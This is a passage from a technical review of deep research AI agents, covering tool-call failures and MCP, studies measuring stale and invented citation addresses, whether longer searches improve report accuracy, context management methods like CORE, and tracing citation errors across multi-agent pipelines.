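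When a tool call fails and the model has to handle the error, the host adds the error message to the context and sends everything back to the model, which tries again. For an agent with 60,000 tokens in its context window, five failed page fetches would add more than 300,000 input tokens to the job without providing any new evidence. Ding and colleagues observed this kind of growth in their tests and recommend that hosts detect and stop such loops.

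A server can avoid some of this by retrying temporary failures itself before it reports an error. The model then receives only the final result. But if the search service refuses a request because of a rate limit, immediate retries can make the problem worse, so the server should wait longer between attempts and report the error after a few tries.

In a deep research system, a tool error can affect agents that never saw it. A reader agent should therefore report a failed fetch along with its summary, so that the orchestrator can look for another source.

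Bug reports don't measure how often calls fail, and direct API calls can have the same problems with keys, formats and oversized results. The study therefore shows where MCP developers should test their software, but not whether MCP is less reliable than the alternatives.

### A test that could settle the dispute

A fair comparison would use the same model, scaffolding, search service and questions, and change only how the model reaches the service. It would also record and replay the search results, so that the same query always returned the same text. Otherwise, a change in the search index could look like an effect of the protocol.

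The main comparisons would be:

| Connection | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Two search functions that call the API directly | The starting point for the other comparisons |
| The same two functions through MCP | The effect of the protocol itself |
| MCP with 48 additional tools | The effect of a long tool list |
| MCP with 50 tools and progressive disclosure | Whether the savings outweigh the extra lookups |
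| A CLI for the same search service | The effect of having the model write commands |

The testers should run every question several times on each version, because a model may take a different number of steps on each attempt. They should record correct answers, cached and uncached tokens, total price, time and failed calls. They could also put the retrieved text directly into the prompt, without any tools, to answer the question that *Help or Hurdle?* left open.

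*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* comes close to this design, but it uses ALFWorld, a simulation where agents don't face paywalls, outdated pages or conflicting sources. For web research, the most useful result would be the difference between calling the functions directly and calling the same functions through MCP. If the definitions and results are identical, the model receives the same text either way, so the scores and token counts should be nearly equal. A clear gap would mean that the host or server was changing something, which the developer could find by comparing the two logs.

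## Whether the cited web addresses exist

Citations are supposed to let a reader check a report without repeating the research. OpenAI promised this for its deep research product, and WebGPT's raters depended on it. Readers have to open the links, which users rarely do, according to *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). The links also have to work. If the link cited for a battery price is broken, the reader can't tell whether the page has moved or never existed.

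### How an address gets into a report

Language models are good at imitating the form of a reference. When 26 models generated biomedical references, 55.4% of the 24,518 responses had titles that an automated bibliographic search couldn't find, according to *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026). For the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%.

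A research agent has search results to draw on, so it doesn't need to rely on memory. But the risk of a wrong address still depends on who writes it, the model or the software around it:

| What the model writes | What the software does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An address from memory | Nothing | The model can invent the address |
| An address copied from a search result | Nothing | The model can change a character or blend two addresses |
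| The number of a source | Inserts the address that the search tool returned | The model can pick the wrong source, but can't invent an address |

The system by Câmara and colleagues works in the third way, with identifiers instead of numbers. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the agent that writes the report can draw on a numbered list of every address the other agents have verified. This approach is easiest when the search tool returns each address in its own field.

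Most citations in ordinary chatbot use come from search results. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. About 95% of the addresses ChatGPT cited appeared in its search results. The share was 92.7% for GPT-4o and 99.9% for the newer GPT-5.2.

A host can find the remaining addresses by comparing every citation with the list of addresses its tools returned. The comparison takes almost no time and doesn't require contacting any website, so it works even for sites that block automated visitors. An address that isn't on the list may still be real, but there is no record that the agent found it.

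### Citations that point to a passage

Some model providers go further and have software tie each statement to a passage. With Anthropic's citation feature, the developer supplies the documents along with the question. The software cuts them into sentences, or the developer can divide them differently, and the model refers to these pieces as it writes, according to Anthropic. The software then turns each reference into a quotation and a position in the document. For a battery report, the result could look like this:

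```json
{
  "type": "char_location",
  "cited_text": "Car packs cost $100/kWh in 2025.",
  "document_index": 0,
  "document_title": "Battery pack prices",
  "start_char_index": 212,
  "end_char_index": 244
}
```

The quotation runs from character 212 up to, but not including, character 244 of the first document. Because the software extracts the quotation, the model can't misquote it. Anthropic's *Citations* guarantees that every citation contains a valid pointer to one of the supplied documents.

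That guarantee covers only the text the developer supplied. The example contains no web address, so the host has to record which page was document 0. If the host fetched the page a month ago and the page has since gone offline, the pointer is still valid. A valid pointer can also lead to a sentence that doesn't support the statement.

### Stale and invented addresses

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether cited addresses work and, if not, whether they ever did. Their test had three steps:

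1. **Request the address.** The software first sent a HEAD request, which asks for a page's status without its content. If the site refused that kind of request, the software asked for the page itself.
2. **Look for an error.** An address was *non-resolving* if the site returned an error code, the connection failed or the request timed out. The researchers made an exception for code 403 ("forbidden"), because sites often send it to automated visitors.
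3. **Search the archive.** The software looked up each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive had a copy from any date, the address was *stale*, meaning that the page had once existed. If it had none, the address was *hallucinated*.

The researchers applied this test to existing reports from DRBench, a set of 100 research tasks in Chinese and English on subjects such as finance, science and technology. They analyzed ten systems from three companies:

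| System | Addresses | Non-resolving | Stale | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
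| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

These are the source of the paper's main figures, 5% to 18% non-resolving and 3% to 13% hallucinated. The paper says the ten systems produced 53,090 addresses, but the counts in the table add up to only 23,269. The larger number probably covers the whole DRBench collection, which has reports from 23 systems. The researchers left out 13 of those systems, including three whose addresses were all hallucinated, which they took as a sign that these three hadn't really searched the web.

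#### Two deep research systems

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research systems invent a larger share of their addresses than models with ordinary search do, 10.7% against 4.8%. However, Gemini supplied almost three-quarters of the addresses in the deep research group, and OpenAI's deep research system had a lower rate than six of the eight models with ordinary search. The difference therefore reflects Gemini's product more than deep research in general.

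The two products also failed in different ways. About 65% of OpenAI's non-resolving addresses were stale, which suggests that its system had found real pages that later disappeared. Most of Gemini's had no archived copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of only 4.8% with ordinary search, so the problem probably came from how the deep research product handled its sources. The researchers suggest that it blended the addresses of several pages, while OpenAI's may have cited only pages it had visited, but they couldn't inspect either system to check.

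The four GPT models had no stale addresses, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models invented addresses. But each model had only 18 to 35 failed addresses, and some real pages normally disappear. The archive lookup may also have failed to recognize these models' addresses, for example because they contained added tracking codes.

#### Differences by field

The second part of the study used ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 produced 168,021 addresses, of which 8.2% did not resolve. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude's rate was especially high in medicine, at 17.4%, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini.

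These addresses came from the search data that accompanied each answer, not from the text the model wrote. For OpenAI, that data includes every page the model consulted, whether or not the answer cited it. The differences between fields are therefore probably due more to dead pages in the search indexes than to models inventing addresses. For example, medical organizations often move or replace their guidelines, so an old index will contain more broken links.

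GPT-5.1's non-resolving rate of 8.5% also depends on how the researchers treated Reddit, which supplied 18.2% of its addresses. Reddit limits automated requests, so the researchers checked some of its addresses by hand and then counted all the Reddit addresses as working. If none had worked, the rate would have been 26.7%.

### How reliable the "hallucinated" label is

The Wayback Machine hasn't saved every page, so a real page that disappeared before the archive copied it counts as hallucinated, which makes the rate too high. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still call their rates lower bounds, partly because they didn't count 403 responses as failures. The test would therefore miss an invented address on a site that blocks automated visitors. But the study doesn't show that this happens more often than real pages are counted as hallucinated, so its rates are better read as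 estimates.

Amani and colleagues ran nearly the same test on newer models, sending 1,000 prompts to each. Their results give an idea of how often the test mislabels real pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited 6,790 addresses, all of which its search tool had returned, yet the test labelled 121 of them (1.8%) as hallucinated. Claude can't have invented those 121 addresses, which were almost certainly real pages that had disappeared or didn't respond properly to the check.

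The donated ChatGPT conversations show the same problem. The test labeled 2.0% of the addresses from search results as hallucinated, but only 1.0% of the other addresses. If the label mainly detected invented addresses, the rate should be higher for those that didn't come from search results.

If Rao and colleagues' test also mislabeled about 2% of real addresses, that would explain more than half of OpenAI deep research's 3.5% but only a small part of Gemini's 13.3%.

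Temporary failures can distort the results even more. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked 4,863 identifiers of papers and clinical trials that three models had cited while using biomedical search tools. The first check overstated the number of invented identifiers more than tenfold because it treated rate-limit errors as missing records. Retrying the failed requests reduced the count to about 35 (0.7%). Most of GLM-5.1's invented identifiers were clinical trial numbers that its output attributed to training knowledge.

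A failed download is even weaker evidence that an address doesn't exist. Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58.3% of 396,670 cited addresses while following the sites' rules for crawlers. Many of the failures came from forums that block automated visitors, so they don't show that the other 41.7% didn't exist.

#### Newer models

Most of the DRBench systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models do better. In Amani and colleagues' test with the same 1,000 prompts, the hallucinated share was about 0.2% for GPT-5.3 and 0.1% for Grok-4.3.

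*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by giving them web search and having them write cited reports. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, as did 98.7% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 94.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The rates were lower for two open models, Llama 4 Maverick (80.8%) and OSS-120B (83.9%). The test counted blocked pages and timeouts as failures, so the models probably invented fewer addresses than the failure rates suggest.

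Invented addresses therefore seem uncommon when a current leading model has a working search tool. But neither study gives separate results for OpenAI's or Google's deep research products, so it isn't clear whether Google has fixed the problem that Rao and colleagues found.

### Checking links before the reader sees them

Rao and colleagues also released a free tool called urlhealth, which an agent can use to check its links before it finishes a report. It is only 83 lines of Python. According to PyPI's *urlhealth*, it gives each address one of four labels:

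| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `LIVE` | The site returned the page normally (code 200) |
| `DEAD` | The site reported that the page doesn't exist (code 404), but the Wayback Machine has a copy |
| `LIKELY_HALLUCINATED` | The site returned code 404, and the Wayback Machine has no copy |
| `UNKNOWN` | The site returned any other code, or the connection failed |

For a dead page, the tool also returns the address of the archived copy. An agent can cite that copy but should read it first, because the page may have changed between the date of the copy and the agent's visit.

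To test the tool, the researchers gave three models 435 of the ExpertQA questions. GPT-5.1 and Claude could search and check links in the same turn. Gemini wrote its answer first and checked the links afterward, because Google's interface didn't allow both at once. The models could then replace bad addresses and check again:

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-resolving without the tool | 16.0% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
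| Non-resolving with the tool | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Unknown with the tool | 19.7% | 10.3% | 20.2% |
| Average rounds of checking | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4.1 |

The improvement is large, but its exact size is uncertain. The paper's detailed breakdown of dead and likely hallucinated addresses adds up to 2.4% for GPT-5.1, 0.7% for Gemini and 0.5% for Claude, which doesn't match the figures in its text. The comparison may also be uneven, because the addresses without the tool probably came from the search data, as in the main ExpertQA test, while the models proposed those with the tool. GPT-5.1 averaged 46.4 addresses per question in the main test but proposed only 11.1 here, so part of the improvement may come from counting a different set of addresses.

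A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. 48 hallucinated addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of checking, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers didn't work. A developer can avoid this by having the software remove flagged addresses instead of relying on the model to do it. The agent would then have to find another source or drop the statement.

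The researchers opened 600 of the unknown addresses in an automated browser and found that 32% loaded normally, 57% met a paywall or another block, and 11% were dead. They counted the blocked pages as existing, but a block shows only that the website is running. A publisher's site may block an automated browser before checking whether the article exists, so a real address and an invented one can get the same response. For these addresses, the host's record of what the search tool returned is better evidence than another request to the site.

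### What a working link doesn't show

A link can work even if the agent never opened the page, the page has changed since the agent read it, or it is the wrong page. In one of Jeong's examples, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine had remained about 91% effective and cited a real entry in PubMed, a database of medical research. The figure was roughly correct, but the entry was for a study of eye disease that didn't mention a vaccine.

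The right page may also lack the cited fact. *MIRA* (2026) presents a system for writing illustrated reports and includes several samples with notes on their accuracy. Every reference address in the sample reports worked, but some claims were missing from the cited page or appeared there only in part.

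## Whether more searching makes reports more accurate

If a cited page lacks a fact an agent needs, the agent can search for a better page. Developers of search agents therefore expect longer searches to help, and their tests on hard questions mostly support this. But Onweller and colleagues found that the cited pages supported a smaller share of statements when agents could search more. The developers and Onweller's group measured different things, and the evidence for the Onweller finding is weaker than it appears from the figures.

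### Scores on hard questions

*IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tested the widest range of limits, from 2 to 2,048 turns, on 200 BrowseComp questions. A turn is one round of reasoning followed by an action. Accuracy rose from 5.5% to 50.1%, with the steepest gains between 16 and 128 turns. (The paper's abstract gives 3.5% and 42.5% without explaining the difference.) Even with the highest limit, the agent used only about 80 turns on average, so the result doesn't show that thousands of searches are useful.

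OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* (2026) reports a similar rise for newer models. The questions ask for lists, and an answer counts only if it has every item and no extras. These are three of the combinations from August 2026:

| Model and search service | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns | Cost per question, 1 turn | Cost per question, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI | 45.0% | 67.0% | 75.0% | $0.15 | $0.57 |
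| Claude Opus 5, Parallel | 34.8% | 58.0% | 77.0% | $0.12 | $3.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Perplexity | 38.0% | 60.0% | 73.0% | $0.01 | $0.10 |

Some combinations answered only 100 questions, so gaps of a few points between them mean little, but the gains from extra turns are much larger. An answer with extra items counts as wrong, so the models can't have gained by padding their lists.

In *InfoMosaic-Bench* (2025), however, accuracy leveled off after only 8 tool calls, and further calls sometimes lowered it by adding redundant information. *W&D* (2026) let agents make several calls in each turn. With a limit of 10 turns, more calls per turn kept helping, but with a limit of 100 turns, a moderate number of calls per turn worked best.

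*MiroThinker* (2025) reported that its model, which could make up to 600 tool calls per task, improved predictably with more interaction. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), from the same developers, argues instead that longer runs don't reliably help, because an agent can repeat itself or build on its own mistakes. A newer model did 16.7% better on five benchmarks than an earlier one of the same size, with about 43% fewer rounds.

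Checking each step helped even more, raising accuracy on 295 hard BrowseComp questions from 32.1% to 58.5% and cutting the average number of steps from 1,185 to 211. The developers had picked questions that the model often failed without these checks, which probably exaggerates the gain. On the full benchmark, the complete system gained 14.2 points.

A better search engine can also improve accuracy with fewer searches. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026), GPT-5 answered 55.9% of questions correctly with a keyword-based search method and 70.1% with one that compares meanings, and it made fewer searches with the second method.

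#### Why long runs often fail

Comparing an agent's short runs with its long ones is different from testing it with a higher limit. In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025), runs with more than 40 tool calls were correct only 17.5% of the time. Hard questions take more searches, so this figure doesn't show that the searches caused the errors.

*DeepDive* (2025) found both patterns in one model. Raising the limit on calls made the model more accurate on BrowseComp, but when it answered the same question several times, the answers that took fewer calls tended to be more accurate. A likely reason is that a run stops soon after it finds the right page, while a run following a wrong lead keeps searching. The difficulty of the question can't explain the difference, since every run had the same question. Picking the shortest of several finished runs is therefore a good rule, but forcing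 every run to be short would cut off those that needed more calls.

Most of these tests score a short answer or a list. *LifeSearch* (2026) scores reports, including their evidence and sources. It found that systems with more interactions generally scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.76 across 12 systems. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86 interactions and scored 63.4%, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11 and scored 37.1%. But these models differ in much more than how often they search, and *LifeSearch* warns against treating the correlation as causal.

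### Checking statements against their sources

Onweller and colleagues, who work at the professional services firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, checked more than the links in the 14 models' reports. They took their 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench, a set of report tasks, and from BrowseComp, and evaluated each report like this:

1. A program splits the report into sentences and finds the citations, without using a language model.
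2. It pairs each sentence with its citation. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program also assigns it to all the preceding sentences in the passage that have none.
3. Software fetches each cited page and checks that the link works.
4. An LLM judge decides whether the page is about the same topic as the sentence.
5. An LLM judge decides whether the page supports the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. The sentence fails if the page contradicts them, doesn't mention them or leaves the matter uncertain.

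The last step measures citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand.

| Model | Produced a cited report | Link works | Same topic | Passed fact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
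| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
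| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of statements passed the fact check. The figures for completed reports fit 30 questions per model, or a multiple of 30, better than 130, so each model may have answered only some of the questions.

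A statement that fails this check may still be true, because the fact may appear on a different page. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* tested whether statements in 50 reports agreed with evidence from the web, and ChatGPT-5.4 Deep Research scored 85.5 out of 100. The gap between that score and GPT-5.4's 47.7% in Onweller and colleagues' test has several possible causes. The two tests used different questions and software, and a true statement with the wrong citation could pass a general fact check but fail theirs.

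#### From 2 to 150 tool calls

For the depth experiment, the researchers set seven limits on the number of tool calls. These are the shares of statements that passed the fact check:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

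At every limit, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic. GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 percentage points and Claude's by 22, an average of 42. The paper reports this average as a 42% fall, but relative to their starting scores, GPT-5.4 fell by 79% and Claude by 28%.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. On this view, a model with more passages in its context window is more likely to mix up their facts or cite the wrong passage.

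### How strong the depth experiment is

The samples may have been tiny, and the paper gives no counts or margins of error for these runs. GPT-5.4's 78.6% at two calls matches 11 supported statements out of 14, and Claude's 80% could mean 4 out of 5. With only 14 statements, the true rate behind a 78.6% result could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 92%. This matters because more than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls, and it lost only 9 points between 10 and 100.

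The experiment also limited how many calls the agents could make, but the number they actually made was not reported. A model may use only a small part of its allowance, as Chen and colleagues' agent did, so some of the runs with high limits may have been similar in length.

The depth runs also don't match the main test. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in the main test, higher than in any depth run with a limit above two calls. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, lower than in any of its depth runs. Differences in the questions or settings must also have affected the scores, unless the samples were small enough for chance to explain the gaps.

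#### How much of the page the judge read

For the topic check, the researchers cut each page to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They don't say whether they did the same for the fact check. If they did, a price in a table halfway down a long page would count as missing, even if the agent had read it correctly. The opening of a page usually reveals its topic, so cutting pages for both checks would produce high topic scores and low fact-check scores.

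This could explain part of the low scores in the main test. It could explain why scores fell with depth only if agents with higher call limits cited longer pages or took more facts from further down the page. That is plausible, since an agent with more calls has more chances to look for details, but the experiment doesn't test it.

#### Harder statements

An agent limited to two search calls might write that battery prices have fallen over ten years, a claim that many web pages support. With 150 calls, it might give the price for each year and battery chemistry. The longer report could be more useful but still fail more accuracy checks.

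*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) reports a controlled study in which a small model wrote cited summaries for 63 research questions, using either papers its search had found or papers human experts had cited on the same question. When the model saw only 400 characters of each source, an automatic checker found support for 45% of its cited claims with the papers from search and 37% with the experts' papers. Chaganti attributes the difference to the experts' papers leading the model to make harder claims.

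When the model saw 1,500 characters of each source, both figures rose to 58%. Showing it more of each source improved the citations without reducing the number of sources. A small model on a laptop may behave differently from GPT-5.4, but the result suggests that longer searches may make citations worse if the agent shortens each source to fit more of them.

#### Statements that share citations

Assigning one citation to several sentences can unfairly lower a report's score. Suppose a paragraph has two sentences of background on batteries, followed by a price with a citation. The citation may apply only to the price, but the program also checks the background against the cited page. If reports from longer searches contain more uncited background like this, their scores will fall even if the agent uses its sources equally well.

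The reverse problem occurs when one sentence has several citations. A sentence that compares prices in 2024 and 2025 may need one page for each year. Onweller and colleagues judge each page separately, so both pages can fail even though together they support the sentence. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) raises the same objection to DeepResearch Bench's method of checking citations. Longer searches give an agent more sources to combine, so they probably make this problem worse.

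Even so, the decline is probably real for at least some models, because Claude's score fell at almost every step and there is a plausible mechanism. The experiment is much weaker evidence for the size of the decline, or for information overload as its only cause.

### One answer or many statements

An agent looking for one fact can leave everything else it reads out of its answer, although the unsuccessful searches still cost money. If each search has an independent 5% chance of finding the right page, the agent will find it about 10% of the time with two searches and about 92% of the time with 50.

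A report keeps much of what the agent finds, so more searching usually means more statements, and the report can contain more errors even if the agent is just as careful with each one. If each statement independently has a 95% chance of matching its source, the chance that all of them match in a report with 40 statements is only about 13%.

The same model can therefore do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 answered 83.7% of BrowseComp questions correctly as a single agent. In the depth experiment, it lost 22 points on the fact check.

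The share of supported statements also doesn't show how many statements a report makes. A report with 11 supported statements out of 14 has 3 unsupported ones, while a report with 58 out of 100 has more supported statements but also 42 unsupported ones. The longer report suits a reader who will check the sources, but the shorter one is safer for a reader who won't.

In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research averaged 111 supported citations per report, far more than its rivals, but a larger share of Perplexity's citations were supported. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) similarly found that search tools could add supporting evidence to Chinese legal reports without making their citations more trustworthy, and that denser citations could multiply the errors. It calls for better control over which authorities a system selects and how it describes them, but doesn't recommend citing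 less, since legal research needs enough authorities.

### Searching more while reading less

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens as old results fill an agent's context window. Four open models often gave up or gave a wrong answer with low confidence long before the window was full, even on questions they usually answered correctly. Telling them to continue barely helped. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, the share of runs that ended this way fell from 58.2% to 57.8%.

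Changing what stayed in the window worked better. These are some of the results for Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp, with a limit of 100 turns:

| What the software does | Correct | Average tool calls | Gave up or gave a doubtful wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 35.0% | 21.7 | 53.4% | 0.0% |
| Keeps only the latest results | 43.8% | 40.5 | 33.8% | 4.2% |
| Summarizes every 10 turns | 46.6% | 53.7 | 1.8% | 38.4% |
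| Gives parts of the work to other agents, which return summaries | 54.0% | 57.4 | 6.4% | 30.4% |

Each method led the model to search more, and accuracy rose, but many of the runs in which the model would have given up reached the turn limit instead. The best method also depends on the model. GLM-4.7 averaged 60.4% across three benchmarks with summaries, compared with 57.5% when the work was divided among agents.

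This kind of control is called context management. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), turning it off lowered one model's BrowseComp accuracy by 10.7 points. But it can also remove information the agent needs. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) found that tenfold compression cut task completion within 24 turns from 83% to 66%, as the agent used calls to recover lost information.

#### CORE

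Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, try to keep unneeded text out of the window in the first place. Their software works with existing models and needs no extra training:

1. It divides every document into overlapping passages of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. For each query, it finds the 300 passages closest in meaning. Another model compares these with the query in more detail and selects 10.
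3. The agent receives only the best-matching snippet from each passage, usually about a tenth of its length.
4. If a snippet isn't enough, the agent can ask for more from that document. CORE finds the most relevant passage in it and returns that passage with the one before it.
5. If a later search finds a snippet the agent has already received, CORE sends a short reference instead of the text.

When searching for battery prices, the agent might first see only "Storage packs fell to $80/kWh". It could then expand the source to find out which year the price is for and whether it is an estimate.

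The researchers compared CORE with two other open-source systems, using the same models and document collections. With GPT-5.4, the shares of correct answers were:

| Test | Documents | Tongyi DeepResearch | OpenResearcher | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100,000 | 84.7% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| BrowseComp-Wikipedia | 6 million | 30.2% | 42.7% | 51.3% |
| BrowseComp-Plus-CM | 553 million | 50.9% | 56.1% | 68.4% |

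The last test has only 57 questions, so CORE's 12-point lead over OpenResearcher amounts to seven questions. On BrowseComp-Plus, CORE made 16.8 searches per question and Tongyi DeepResearch made 4.5, but CORE's median peak context was about 43,000 tokens, compared with 93,500 for Tongyi DeepResearch. GPT-5.4 could therefore search almost four times as often with less than half as much text in its context window.

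A separate test on BrowseComp-Plus measured how CORE's features affected accuracy. A 30-billion-parameter model answered 4.6% of the questions correctly without search, 62.6% with whole passages and 70.8% with snippets. Adding expansion and the removal of repeats raised accuracy to 80.1%, though the researchers didn't test them separately. OpenResearcher reached 79.9% with the same model, so CORE's advantage on this test was negligible.

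All these tests use short answers and fixed document collections, and Vuong and colleagues leave research reports to future work. CORE's snippets are about 100 tokens (roughly 400 characters), which is close to the setting in which Chaganti's model supported its claims least well. The comparison is rough because CORE picks the best-matching text, while Chaganti's model saw the start of each source. Still, it's another reason for an agent to read more of a source before citing it.

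### An experiment on reports

To find out whether searching itself harms reports, researchers would need to keep the difficulty of the statements the same. They could choose 50 questions and list 20 points that every report must cover, such as the price of car batteries in 2020. Agents would search a saved collection of pages with limits of 2, 10, 50 and 150 calls, and repeat each task several times.

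The researchers would record the calls each agent made and save the text it received. Each statement would have its own citations, and a judge would compare it with the combined full text of the pages it cites. People would check a sample of the judge's decisions at each limit, because the judge might make more mistakes on longer reports. The results should include the number of correct and supported points as well as the percentage, so that an agent couldn't score well by leaving out the hard ones.

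A further test would separate the effect of more searching from the effect of the irrelevant text it returns. The same model would write reports from the full results of a 150-call search and from only the passages in those results that bear on the 20 points. It would also write from the results of a two-call search, padded with irrelevant text to the length of the full 150-call results.

If the selected passages led to better-supported reports than the full results, agents should search widely and filter before writing. If the irrelevant text harmed the two-call reports just as much, the main problem would be the amount of text, regardless of how the agent had found it. If the reports were equally well supported at every limit once the points were fixed, the drop that Onweller and colleagues measured would probably have come from harder statements or from how they checked those statements.

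## Where evidence is lost or overstated between page and report

A fact check of a finished report can show that a page doesn't support a sentence, but not how the error arose. A snippet may have left out a qualification, an agent may have misread its sources, or the final writer may have attached the wrong citation. STORM, an academic forerunner of today's deep research systems, scored about 85% on both citation precision and citation recall. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. According to Rao and colleagues, most of STORM's remaining errors were inaccurate paraphrases and connections that weren't in the sources.

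### Judging each agent by its own inputs

*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, by Eran Hirsch and colleagues, presents a test that traces an error to the agent that introduced it. The test compares an agent's writing only with the material it received, so an agent that faithfully repeats another agent's mistake passes.

Suppose an orchestrator receives these notes:

```text
Car packs cost $100/kWh in 2025. [3]
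Storage packs cost $80/kWh in 2025. [5]
```

It writes, "In 2025, storage packs cost $20/kWh less than car packs [3][5]." An LLM judge copies out every passage in the notes that supports this sentence. The test then runs four checks and stops at the first failure:

| Check | How the example could fail | Error type |
|---|---|---|
| Do the passages fully support the sentence? | The sentence adds that a new chemistry explains the gap | Hallucination |
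| Do the passages with citations support it on their own? | The note on storage packs has no citation | Reliance on uncited input |
| Does the sentence have a citation? | The orchestrator drops both citations | Uncited output |
| Do its citations cover the passages it needs? | The orchestrator cites only [3] | Insufficient citations |

The original sentence passes all four. For a snippet copied from a page, the test only checks whether the full page supports it, since cutting out a passage can change its meaning.

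The study uses "hallucination" narrowly, for claims the orchestrator adds that weren't in the notes it received. In one example, an orchestrator made claims about Japanese consumers that its notes didn't support, and the test counted the sentence as a hallucination even though the cited page discussed some of the same points.

### Results for three systems

The researchers tested Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the top three open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench's leaderboard in May 2026. They sampled up to 10 sentences per agent in each of 20 tasks. In these systems, searcher agents collect snippets or summaries, researcher agents turn them into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. MS-Agent also has a reporter agent that drafts the chapters.

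| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in searchers' snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Errors in searchers' summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Errors in researchers' notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Errors by the reporter | No such agent | 61.6% | No such agent |
| Errors by the orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Citation recall of the final report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
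| Final errors that arose at the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |

Agents did best when they worked from one page at a time. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarize each page separately, while AI-Q's search service writes one summary of all the pages it returns for a query. The systems also use different models, which probably explains why TrajectoryKit's summaries were worse than MS-Agent's.

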